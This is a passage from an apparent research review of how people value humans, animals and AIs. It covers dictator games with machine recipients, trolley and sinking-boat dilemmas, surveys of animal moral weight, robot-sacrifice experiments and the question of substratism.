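| A human partner, with no machine involved | – | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person, through a machine | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| Participants were not told | 132 | 14.5% |
| The machine | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |

People shared far more with the same machine when a human would end up with the money. Much of the apparent generosity towards machines in such games may therefore be meant for the people who would receive the money.

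The last row is a useful baseline, like the rock in the 26-entity survey. People sometimes gave up money even when they knew that nobody would get it, perhaps because they were confused, wanted to look good to the researchers or preferred the option with the larger total. Telling participants that the machine would earn the money raised the rate by only four percentage points. Concern for the machine itself can explain at most that difference, which could also come from participants who suspected that a person would get the money after all.

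Because the 30 choices offered different amounts, von Schenk and colleagues could also estimate how much people would pay to benefit a partner, which a single $100 split cannot show. Their model assumes that participants who are better off than their partner value an outcome at (1 − β) times their own money plus β times the partner's. They would therefore pay up to β/(1 − β) pounds to give the partner one more pound. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so participants would pay just over 50 pence. When the partner was a machine but a human benefited, they would pay about 31 pence. When no human benefited, β was between −0.01 and 0.05, so they would pay at most about 5 pence.

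These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that people care very little about machines, because one would expect the same figures from people who care about machines but see no point in giving them money. Participants who would refuse to pay £1 so that a program can "earn" £1 might still pay to prevent it from suffering, if they believed it could suffer.

Leaving the rule unstated is worse, because participants can then believe whatever suits them. Among those who played without being told where the money went, 42% said afterwards that nobody received it. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no money at stake, only 18% thought so. Some players seem to have convinced themselves that selfishness would hurt no one. This belief may partly explain low giving in the many experiments where participants weren't told where the money went.

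People can also give or withhold effort. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo report that people who worked with robots performed worse than people who worked with other humans, especially when the team was paid as a whole. They attribute this partly to a lack of altruism towards robots. But the robots also exerted no social pressure, and people may work hard beside a human colleague to avoid looking lazy.

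Cooperation is an even less direct measure, since people often cooperate for their own benefit. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for partners whom participants assumed to be machines. People who cooperate with a machine to earn rewards or avoid punishment may not care about it any more than they did before. The dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient can't reward or punish the giver.

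Researchers can have people pay to spare a chatbot some harm, which avoids the question of what an AI would do with money. The researchers can give the payment to anyone or deduct it from the participant's bonus.

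## The case that experimental choices measure something else

When a participant gives $3 to a dog shelter, her choice shows that she wanted something more than she wanted the money, but not what it was. She may care about dogs, or she may like to think of herself as generous. Sceptics argue that using real money gives participants a reason to choose seriously but does not show which motives led to the choice.

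In many moral dilemmas, people must choose whether to harm one being to save others. Most people accept moral rules against harming the innocent. Someone who refuses to do the harm may be following such a rule, in which case the refusal reveals little about how much they care about the beings they didn't save.

### Worth and the rule against harm

Psychologists call these cases sacrificial dilemmas. In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the participant can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the participant can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing, although either act would kill one person and save five.

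The answer to such a dilemma depends both on how much the lives count and on how strong the rule against taking them is. Let *w* be the worth of one life and *r* the weight of the rule. Killing one being to save *n* others of the same species is then acceptable if

*nw* > *w* + *r*, or *n* − 1 > *r*/*w*.

Answers depend only on the ratio of *r* to *w*. Someone who values pigs highly and has a strong rule against killing them can therefore give the same answer as someone who values pigs little and has a weak rule. If the rule weakened in proportion to worth, people would answer the same way for pigs as for humans.

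People object more to sacrificing a few to save many when the victims are humans than when they are animals, as Caviola, Kahane and colleagues found in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People* (2020). They asked 905 Americans to imagine a virus that would kill 100 beings unless somebody infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. Each participant read about humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs, and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. When the victims were human, 65% said the act was never right, however many it saved, compared with 36% for dogs and 25% for pigs.

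Participants who named a number typically wanted the act to save at least 100 humans, or at least 50 pigs. With 10 victims instead of one, the condition above becomes *n*/10 − 1 > *r*/*w*, so the rule weighs nine times as much as a human life in the human case and four times as much as a pig's life in the pig case. These figures are rough, because the scenario mentioned the number 100 and the calculation leaves out everyone who answered "never".

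The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed, without fully endorsing, the view that rules against harm protect only humans, while the interests of animals can simply be added up. Participants who held this view would have rated infecting ten pigs to save 100 as entirely right, and few did. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people also apply these rules to animals, but more weakly to animals they value less. They call this "multilevel weighted deontology", where deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. However, the differences between animals were small, and only pigs differed reliably from dogs and pandas.

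The way a victim dies can matter as much as the species. In another experiment, 400 people judged whether to kill one zebra to save five zebras, or one human to save five humans:

| Victim | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the victim off a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5.03 | 3.95 |
| Human | 4.19 | 2.86 |

Participants gave higher scores to acts they found more acceptable. They judged pushing a zebra off a bridge about as harshly as diverting a trolley onto a human. If these scores measured only concern, people would have to care about a zebra on a bridge roughly as much as about a human on a railway track.

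### Separating the two motives

In another experiment, with 113 people, Caviola and colleagues tried to separate the rule against harm from the wish to save more lives. Some participants read ten dilemmas about humans, and the rest read the same ten about pigs. In half the dilemmas, harming a few would save a larger number. In the other half, the harm outweighed the benefit, as in killing five to save one, but the person doing it had a selfish reason, such as winning money.

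Someone who cares only about outcomes will object when the harm exceeds the benefit and accept it otherwise. Someone who follows a rule against harm will object every time. Let *U* be the probability that a participant judges by outcomes, and *D* the probability that a participant who does not do so follows the rule. The chance of objecting is then

*U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when the harm exceeds the benefit, and
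(1 − *U*)*D* when the harm saves more.

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives *U*, and dividing the lower line by 1 − *U* gives *D*. The average ratings in each group give a *D* of about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, and a *U* of about 0.25 for humans and 0.34 for pigs. The researchers calculated both quantities for each participant and found a large difference in *D*, while the difference in *U* was small enough to be due to chance.

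People seem more willing to sacrifice pigs mainly because the rule protecting pigs is weaker, not because they are more eager to save them. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish these explanations because it produces only one answer.

The same experiment also weakens the sceptics' case. Participants with more speciesist attitudes tended to have a much weaker rule against harming pigs (a correlation of −0.65), and those who thought pigs more capable of suffering tended to have a stronger one (0.33). The strength of the rule therefore partly depends on how much people think the animal matters.

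People may also resist adding up the value of human lives. Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that one individual is less valuable than two, and participants were less willing to agree about humans than about animals. Some people, then, don't value saving *n* humans at *nw*, so their answers can't be converted into a worth per life.

### Sacrificing one without caring about five

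A person who agrees to sacrifice one person to save five might seem to care a lot about the five. Psychologists often call such answers "utilitarian", after the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's well-being equally. If the label fits, people who would push the stranger off the bridge should also be more willing than others to help strangers in general.

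Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this prediction in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015). They gave 232 Americans four sacrificial dilemmas and seven "greater good" dilemmas, in which doing the most good required generosity or impartiality instead of violence. For example, participants rated how wrong it would be to buy a new mobile phone instead of helping disaster victims, or to support a charity that saves one life at home over one that saves more lives abroad.

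Answers to the two sets of dilemmas were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.17 to 0.09, so any shared motive is probably weak. The result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness towards others.

Some people may accept the sacrifice because harming others bothers them less. In an earlier experiment by Kahane and colleagues, participants who endorsed sacrifices scored somewhat higher on psychopathy (0.29) and were more tolerant of misconduct at work, such as an executive padding an expense account (0.25). In another experiment, participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus that they could give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (−0.12).

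*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) later proposed that utilitarian thinking has two separate parts: willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, and impartial concern for everyone's well-being. In the general public, people with more empathy tended to have more impartial concern but to be less willing to do harm. Among moral philosophers the two parts went together, presumably because many philosophers have worked out a consistent theory. So a person who refuses to sacrifice one to save five could be unusually caring, and a person who agrees could be unusually callous.

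The psychologists Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene dispute how far this goes. They cite experiments by Conway and colleagues (2018), who separated motives by the same method as Caviola and colleagues and found that healthy people who accept sacrifices are also partly motivated by wanting to help others. The two tendencies may cancel out in a simple correlation if some people accept the sacrifice out of concern for the five and others out of indifference to the one.

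### A bonus of up to a dollar

Kahane and colleagues also offered the 232 participants a bonus of up to $1, on top of their 50-cent payment, and let them donate any part of it to charities fighting poverty and disease. Participants gave an average of 36 cents, and 41% gave nothing.

How much participants gave was not significantly related to their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas (0.10), their answers to the greater-good dilemmas (−0.07) or their psychopathy (0.02). The researchers had expected generous participants to find it more wrong to put a new phone before helping disaster victims, but what participants said about the duty to help strangers did not predict whether they helped strangers when they had the chance.

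This could mean that moral views have little influence on giving, but the task may have been too crude to detect it. Someone who cares nothing for strangers and someone who cares a little but wants the dollar will both give zero. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the sum may also have seemed too small to make a difference, since some of the dilemmas mentioned much larger donations.

People may also give nothing because they distrust charities. Kahane and colleagues recognised that a person can be strongly committed to helping everyone and still believe that foreign aid does not work, so their dilemmas stated that the impartial option would do more good. For the real donation, the instructions cited a research centre's view that even small gifts would help save lives, but participants could still doubt it. If people trust one charity more than another, a comparison of gifts to them will reflect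 that difference as well as any difference in concern.

### One mouse or five

A more direct check is to put people in a dilemma that seems real. Bostyn and colleagues did this with fake shocks in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, an experiment at Ghent University in Belgium. First, 208 students answered ten hypothetical sacrificial dilemmas online and completed personality questionnaires. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and faced the dilemma that seemed real.

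Each student saw two cages connected to an electric shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. When the timer reached zero, no mouse was shocked, and a second experimenter explained the deception. A separate group of 83 students only read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

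In the laboratory, 16% of students left the five mice to be shocked, while 34% of the participants who only imagined the choice said they would. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that the wish to look virtuous may influence hypothetical answers more than real choices, or that people without experience of such situations misjudge what they would do.

Students' answers to the ten dilemmas predicted their choice about the imaginary mice but did not significantly predict their choice about the real ones. The odds ratio, for which 1 means no connection, was 2.14 for the imagined choice and 1.35 for the real one. Psychopathy and empathy for other people did not predict the real choice either, nor did a preference for effortful thinking or the importance students attached to being moral.

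Empathy for animals, and for mice in particular, also did not predict what students did. Because there were mice in both cages, a student who loved mice had more reason to spare the five and more reason not to shock the one. Concern for mice may therefore have influenced the choice, but the experiment could not have measured how much students cared about them, however real the shocks seemed. Students with more empathy for animals did feel more uncomfortable about the decision (0.28).

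The hypothetical dilemmas did predict some reactions in the laboratory. Students who had been more willing to accept sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. Their earlier answers seem to have reflected how they felt about such choices better than what they chose.

It is unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. When asked afterwards how certain they had been that no shocks would follow, they gave an average of 55%. Only 12 had been completely certain, most reported strong discomfort, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. But Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019), doubt that discomfort proves the students believed the shocks were real, since many students know about famous experiments with fake shocks.

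People underestimated their readiness to act in the mouse experiment, but they can also overestimate it. Colman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants could redirect the loss of a meal from five children at a Ugandan orphanage to one child. Among British participants, 91% predicted that they would do so but only 80% did, and among Chinese participants the figures were 73% and 49%. Researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by a fixed amount, because they don't know in advance which way people will err.

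### Objections and newer experiments

The strength of the mouse result depends partly on how the students' ratings are analyzed. For each hypothetical dilemma, students had rated both sacrificing the one and refusing to. Bostyn and colleagues entered the two ratings into their analysis separately. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted one from the other, because the students in the laboratory had to choose between the options. The difference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of the real choice (odds ratio 1.56, *p* = 0.077). Plunkett and Greene concluded that the data were about equally compatible with a weak connection and with none.

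Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, pointed out that a significant result for imagined mice and a non-significant one for real mice do not show that the two results differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that point but said the experiment had too few participants for such a test. They rejected the subtraction, partly because it gives the same score to someone who finds both options acceptable and someone who finds neither acceptable. They argued that the dilemmas were of little use for predicting behaviour, whether the true connection was zero or only small. They also called for larger replications by other laboratories.

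Newer experiments have found a connection, including *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which human volunteers received real shocks. But even there, according to Bostyn, a participant's first decision in the laboratory did not help predict the second. Some participants let two people be shocked because they thought pain was easier to bear in company, so they chose the option that hurt more people out of consideration for the victims' feelings.

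*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with bags of money. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy the bags in its path. The 301 participants each made 15 choices, and the researcher carried out a few of these at random. Participants could not lose their own bonus through their own choices. All had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen to save the greater number of people were more likely to save the greater number of bonuses, and those who had let more people die were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed.

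A connection that lasts for years suggests that the dilemmas measure something stable about people, though not necessarily concern. Most of the personality traits that Dickinson tested, including a measure of callous and manipulative tendencies, did not predict the choices as expected. The most reliable predictor was a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. People who did well on it were less likely to destroy three bonuses when they could have destroyed one. Some of the choices that seemed to show a lack of concern may therefore have been made carelessly.

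### Comparing beings instead of people

Plunkett and Greene reply more broadly that critics expect the wrong thing of trolley dilemmas. They compare the critics to someone who faults the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length, for failing to predict who has good eyesight. The illusion shows how vision works in nearly everyone. Similarly, they argue, the contrast between the switch and the footbridge shows how people think about harm, even if it cannot show who is kind. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also argue that hypothetical dilemmas can be informative even if they fail to predict behaviour.

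The same reasoning applies to comparisons between beings. If researchers randomly assign 300 people to read about either a dog or a robot and keep the rest of the wording the same, other differences between the groups will largely cancel out, as in the conjoint experiment on AI features. If the groups then answer differently on average, the change of victim is the likely cause. A single answer from Maria could reflect carelessness or a dislike of pressing buttons, and there are no other answers to average it with. The evidence from Kahane and colleagues and from the mouse experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt conclusions about Maria than to doubt the finding that people protect humans more than pigs.

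Using the same wording for every victim does not remove motives that vary with the victim, such as the rule against harm, which is weaker for pigs than for humans. This difference distorts the results only if researchers want to know how much people value a pig's life apart from any rule. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers define moral status by the protections such rules provide. Under that definition, the strength of the rule is part of what a dilemma should measure.

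Participants' wish to look good may also affect their choices differently depending on the victim. Refusing to harm a dog can make a participant seem kind, but the same participant may worry that refusing to harm a robot would seem foolish.

Comparing hypothetical answers across beings also assumes that hypothetical and real choices differ by about the same amount for each being. The experiments with mice and with orphans' meals give some reason to doubt this, since hypothetical and real choices differed in opposite directions. The experiments involved different types of harm as well as different victims, so either could explain the reversal. To find out which does, researchers would have to run real and hypothetical versions of the same choice for each kind of being.

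## Whether dilemmas give a stable ranking of humans, animals and AIs

If dilemmas show how much people value different kinds of being, the ranking should stay roughly the same when researchers change the emergency, the wording or the participants. Maria's choice of the dog over the robot ranks the two, but it doesn't show whether she values the dog slightly more or a thousand times more. Researchers can learn more by varying how many beings are on each side.

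### From choices to weights

Suppose Maria has to choose several times between saving one human and saving some number of dogs. She saves the human over 10 dogs, but she saves 100 dogs over the human. Let *w* be the value of a dog's life as a fraction of a human's. If Maria always saves the side with the greater total value, then

10*w* < 1 and 100*w* > 1,

so *w* is between 1/100 and 1/10. A further question about 30 dogs would narrow the range.

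Her brother Luis saves the human every time. His answers show only that *w* is below 1/100. He may value a dog at 1/200 of a human or at nothing, or he may think no number of dogs could outweigh a person. Asking him about 10,000 dogs would rule out some of these possibilities, but no number is large enough to distinguish a tiny weight from zero.

The calculation assumes that saving 100 dogs is worth 100 times as much as saving one, but Maria may not value them that way. If the value she places on saving dogs grows with the square root of their number, 10 dogs count as about three and 100 dogs count as 10. The same two choices then imply that *w* is between 1/10 and about 1/3. The ranking depends less on this assumption than the weight does, because a choice between one human and one dog involves no adding up.

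### Sinking boats

*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) used this design with American children and adults. Participants imagined two sinking boats whose passengers could not swim. They could save one boat or answer "can't decide". In four questions, one boat carried one human and the other carried 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. In three more, one boat carried one dog and the other carried 2, 10 or 100 humans. Participants also answered the same seven questions with pigs instead of dogs.

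The researchers recruited 622 people for two experiments. After exclusions, the first had 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults. They answered the one-against-one questions as follows:

| Choice | Participants | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
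| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Given a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs and 61% of adults saved the human. Wilks et al. write in their summary that almost all adults saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.

Young children might simply choose the boat with more passengers, so the researchers also asked about one human and 10 plates. Excluding the children who saved the plates did not change the pattern. Children also favoured humans much less than adults did when each boat had one passenger.

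Wilks et al. combined each person's answers into a single score. Saving one human over *x* dogs earns log₂(2*x*) points, which is 1 point for one dog, 2 for two dogs, 4.32 for 10 and 7.64 for 100. Saving one dog over *x* humans loses the same number of points, and saving the larger group earns nothing. Someone who always saves humans scores 14.96, and someone who values both species equally scores 0.

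On this scale, children averaged 0.24 for dogs and 4.58 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. Maria would score 7.32 for dogs and Luis 14.96. The adult average for dogs falls between their scores, which might suggest that a typical adult values a dog a little less than Maria does.

The averages probably combine two very different groups. If the 61% of adults who saved one human over 100 dogs also saved the human in every other question, each of them scored 14.96, and the other 39% must have averaged about 2. Someone who saves one human over one dog, but two dogs over one human, scores 1, and someone who switches only at 10 dogs scores 3. So most adults chose the human over any number of dogs offered, and the rest, on average, valued a dog at a large fraction of a human. The second group was also mixed, since it included the 8% who would save one dog over one human.

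Participants in the first experiment might have been expressing a personal preference instead of a moral view, so in the second, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. Adults averaged 10.66 for dogs and 12.02 for pigs, and children averaged 1.74 and 5.15. These scores are close to those in the first experiment, but the children may have been guessing what adults think is right.

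Experience with dogs also made a difference. In the first experiment, children who regularly spent time with dogs slightly favoured dogs (an average of −2.26), while other children slightly favoured humans (2.40). Adults who spent time with dogs still strongly favoured humans, but less than other adults did (9.10 against 11.83). These differences were not statistically significant in the smaller second experiment.

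### Trains and snacks

A replication with 412 Polish participants changed both the animals and the emergency. The animals were dogs or chimpanzees, in groups of up to 50. Researchers placed LEGO figures on toy railway tracks and asked children aged 6 to 9 which way a runaway train should go. Adults saw photographs of the figures online.

With one being on each track, 83% of adults spared the human over the dog and 89% over the chimpanzee, compared with 58% and 72% of children. Adults thus gave chimpanzees lower priority than dogs, even though they rated chimpanzees as more intelligent.

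When children chose between saving humans and dogs, most of the apparent difference between Polish and American children came from how many declined to choose. The human was saved by 58% of Polish children and 35% of American children, but more than a third of the American children could not decide, compared with only one Polish child. Among the American children who chose, 56% saved the human.

The researchers also asked who should get a snack that humans, dogs and chimpanzees all love. This time most adults favoured the dog:

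| Who gets the snack | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 29% | 16% |
| Dog | 61% | 71% |
| Chimpanzee | 10% | 13% |

People who put humans first in an emergency may not do so when they hand out small benefits. Most of the Polish adults spared a human over a dog when lives were at stake, so their preference for giving a snack to a dog doesn't show that they value dogs above humans. People are used to feeding dogs and enjoy it, and they may assume that a person can find their own food. Need can't be the whole explanation, because few people chose the chimpanzee, which can't buy snacks either.

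### Asking for a number

Researchers can also ask people directly, without describing an emergency, how many animals equal one human in moral value. The writer Scott Alexander asked 50 readers of his blog. Their median answers were 500 chickens and 35 pigs, and across species the answers seemed to track the number of neurons in the animal's cortex. When a commenter repeated the survey with 263 paid online workers, the medians were only 25 chickens and 5 pigs.

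This was surprising because about 42% of the blog's readers were vegetarians, far more than in the general population, so they would be expected to value animals more. Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* describes a third survey, with 526 responses, designed to explain the difference. Respondents wrote how many of an animal they thought were equal to one human, or "NO NUMBER" if they thought no quantity was.

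The results depended heavily on what the researchers did with the second kind of answer:

| Animal | Median number equal to one human, counting "no number" as larger than any number | Median, leaving "no number" out |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 50 | 10 |
| Chimpanzee | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2 | 1 |

The first method gives results close to Alexander's, and the second gives results close to the commenter's. Alexander had told his readers they could leave a question blank or enter 99999, which he would treat as "basically infinity". The commenter had not offered this option.

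Neither method is clearly right. Leaving out the refusals removes many of the people who value animals least, so the median for lobsters may reflect mainly the people who care most about lobsters. Counting the refusals as very large numbers assumes that these respondents think animals are worth almost nothing, when some may think that humans and animals can't be compared. The problem is common in surveys of this kind. Rethink Priorities cites one in which people in two countries weighed cash payments against saving lives, and 46% always chose the same option, whatever the amounts.

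A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. For most species, many respondents said that one animal was equal to one human, while many others gave no number. Adults were similarly divided in the sinking-boats experiment. According to Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* (2019), 20% to 40% of respondents said the question didn't apply to particular animals. With so many people at the two extremes, a small change in the size of either group can move the median a long way.

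The broad order was the same in all three surveys. Chimpanzees and elephants came closest to humans, followed by cows and pigs, then chickens and lobsters. But the order of animals with similar values differed between surveys. Alexander's readers valued a pig more than a cow, while the commenter's respondents did the reverse.

The numbers also conflict with the choices people make in dilemmas. Even by the method less favourable to animals, at least half of the Rethink Priorities respondents thought that 50 pigs or fewer were equal to one human, which implies that they should save 100 pigs over one human. Yet Wilks et al. report that most adults, recruited through the same website for paid tasks, chose to save the human. People may believe that 50 pigs matter as much as a person and still feel a special duty to rescue fellow humans. Or they may write down a number without thinking about what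 it implies.

### Emotion and reason

The strength of people's priorities also depends on how they approach the question. In experiments with 3,288 participants in total, Caviola and Capraro told some people to rely on their emotions and others to rely on reason. They also told each group that many people believe its approach leads to good decisions.

| Measure | Told to rely on emotion | Told to rely on reason |
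|---|---|---|
| Saving a human over a chimpanzee (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Saving a dog over a pig (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Share of $100 for humans, the rest for animals | $55.20 | $72.86 |
| Share of $100 for dogs, the rest for pigs | $74.36 | $63.31 |

On the 7-point scale, 4 meant flipping a coin. The order was the same under both instructions, with participants on average favouring humans over animals and dogs over pigs. But relying on emotion weakened the priority for humans and strengthened it for dogs. Participants who relied on emotion favoured dogs over pigs about as strongly as they favoured humans over chimpanzees, and they divided the $100 between humans and animals almost equally.

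Another experiment compared humans and dogs with chimpanzees, elephants and pigs. The average priority for dogs was 5.16 among participants who relied on emotion and 4.29 among those who relied on reason. The second figure is close to the midpoint, which indicates no preference. The priority for humans was well above the midpoint in both groups (5.70 and 6.17, respectively).

As Caviola and Capraro acknowledge, participants may have just given the answers they considered emotional or rational, without thinking any differently. However, in one of their studies, some participants were not instructed to rely on emotion or reason. Within that group, those who said they had relied on reason prioritized humans more than those who said they had relied on emotion. The group's average priority for humans also fell between the averages of the two instructed groups.

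Details that make a dilemma vivid, such as photographs or a countdown, might therefore change the strength of the result. Two experiments could find different gaps between humans and dogs because one was more upsetting to read.

### Sacrificing a robot

*Saving the robot or the human?* (Nijssen, Müller and colleagues, 2019) asked adults whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot that looked human or a robot that looked like a machine. Participants first read a story that either was neutral or gave the robot human qualities, according to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post by The NESS about the research.

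Participants were more willing to sacrifice a robot than a human. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story described it as having thoughts and experiences. In a second experiment, participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot described as having feelings than one described as able to act on its own initiative. This agrees with Gray and colleagues' findings on experience and agency.

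The universities involved publicized a more startling result. LMU Munich's press release, *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), reports that many participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare a robot with emotional qualities. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), from Radboud University in the Netherlands, opens with the claim that, under certain conditions, people will sacrifice human lives to save a robot.

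Participants who refused to sacrifice the robot may have been following a rule against harming the innocent, which they extended to a robot that seemed able to suffer. Their refusal doesn't imply that they valued one robot more than several people, just as refusing to sacrifice a human doesn't imply valuing one human more than several. The experiment can therefore show which victims people are more reluctant to sacrifice, but not how many humans a robot is worth to them.

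The story also told participants something about the robot, while the injured people remained anonymous. Wilks et al. cite research suggesting that people value individuals more when they have names. A story about one of the injured people might have made participants more willing to sacrifice the robot. But familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the second experiment, a story about the robot's initiative also made it more familiar, yet participants were more willing to sacrifice the robot after that story than after one about its feelings.

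Nijssen's later research suggests that the answer also depends on whose life is in danger. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, a news article about that work, reports that adults tend to be more inclined to save a robot that looks human. But when their own lives needed saving, the robot's human appearance made them distrust it.

Descriptions can lower concern for robots as well as raise it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, asked people about imaginary robots that looked and behaved exactly like humans. Participants had less moral concern for those described as workers in hazardous environments. The conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues likewise found that how wrong people think it is to harm an AI depends on features such as its body and whether it acts on moral judgments. "AI" is therefore too broad a category to have a single place in a ranking.

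### Why the results do not form one scale

It would be convenient to use humans as a common yardstick. If one experiment compares dogs with humans and another compares robots with humans, researchers could try to combine the two and rank dogs against robots. The experiments differ too much for this:

| Feature | Sinking boats | Polish train dilemma | Robot sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which side to save | Which side to harm | Whether to sacrifice one to save a group |
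| Numbers | 1 to 100 | 1 to 50 | One against a group |
| What participants learned about the individuals | Species | Species | Type of body, plus a story |
| Participants | Children and adults | Children and adults | Adults |

Using the same design for dogs and robots would remove these differences but still leave some people's rankings unclear. Suppose Luis saves one human over 100 dogs, and one human over 100 robots. He gives a dog and a robot each less than 1/100 of the weight of a human, but his answers don't show which he gives more. Most American adults gave the same answer as Luis about dogs. To learn how such people rank dogs and robots, researchers must ask them to choose between the two. Wilks et al. added a question like this for animals, about one dog and one pig.

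Even a direct choice would require participants to agree on what happens to the robot. Mamak asks in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* whether a robot is "dead" if its body is destroyed but all its data are stored online. Copies also make it harder to vary the number of robots in a dilemma, because ten robots that run the same program and share their memories might count as ten beings or as one.

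Participants may also save the human because they think they have to. Mamak argues that current legal systems put human life first, and that someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot to save a person could be committing a crime. A participant who had this in mind would choose the human even if they cared about the robot just as much.

### Which parts of the order hold

Some researchers already treat the order as well established. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a ranked list of rules under which an agent should first minimise harm to humans, then to animals and then to robots, measured by the number harmed. It justifies the list partly by citing research in moral psychology. The list has no weights, so sparing one human takes priority over sparing any number of animals. The 61% of adults who saved one human over 100 dogs answered consistently with that rule,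 but most children's answers conflict with it.

The best-supported part of the ranking is that adults put humans before animals when lives are at stake. They did so with dogs, pigs and chimpanzees, in two countries, and whether they relied on emotion or reason. Wilks et al. also cite a very large international study of dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences. But this priority applies to humans and animals in general, not to every individual. Wilks et al. suspect that many adults would rather save a puppy than a boat with ten serial killers on it.

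The priority given to dogs over other animals is less stable, because it nearly disappeared in one experiment when participants relied on reason. Children's ranking of humans and dogs depended on whether they spent time with dogs.

There is also reasonable evidence that adults put humans before robots. Participants in the robot experiments were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans. In interviews by De Freitas and colleagues, most people preferred humans to robots even when told the two would be indistinguishable in every way. But stories about a robot's feelings can narrow the gap.

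The evidence that people rank animals above AIs comes mainly from ratings, such as the survey in which every AI scored below an ant. Those ratings covered existing products and robots, from Roomba to Sophia, which most people think have little or no capacity to feel. They are therefore weak evidence of where people would rank an AI they believed could suffer.

The weights people give humans, animals and AIs are much less stable than the order in which they rank them. A dog's life can seem to be worth as much as a human's or less than a hundredth as much, depending on who answers and how researchers ask.

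## Whether low concern for AIs comes from doubt about their minds or from bias

Participants rated every AI below an ant, and Maria left the robot in the fire to save a dog. One explanation is that people doubt AIs have minds. If Maria thinks the robot can't feel the flames, she has little reason to save it for its own sake. The other is bias. She may think a robot's pain would count for less than a dog's even if it were just as intense.

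Such a bias would be substratism, the equivalent of speciesism for AIs. It means giving a being less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. Someone who believes that computer chips can't produce feelings may be wrong, but she is not a substratist in this sense, because she would care about an AI if she thought it could feel.

If doubt about AIs' minds fully explains low concern for them, people should care as much about an AI that thinks and feels like a human as they do about a human. If bias also plays a part, they will still care less about the AI. Researchers can tell participants that an AI feels as much as a human, but they can't make them believe it. A participant who doesn't believe it will look biased, so researchers also need to ask what mental capacities participants think each being has.

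### Chimpanzees with human minds

The same two explanations apply to animals. People may put humans first because they think humans have richer minds, or simply because they are human. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these reasons in six experiments with 2,217 people.

In the first, 250 Americans read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees who were solving puzzles for scientists. Some members of each species could barely communicate and had no self-awareness. Others had some language, made basic plans, and felt grief and guilt. The text stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all of them felt pain equally. Participants then decided who should get a life-saving medicine when there was only enough for one.

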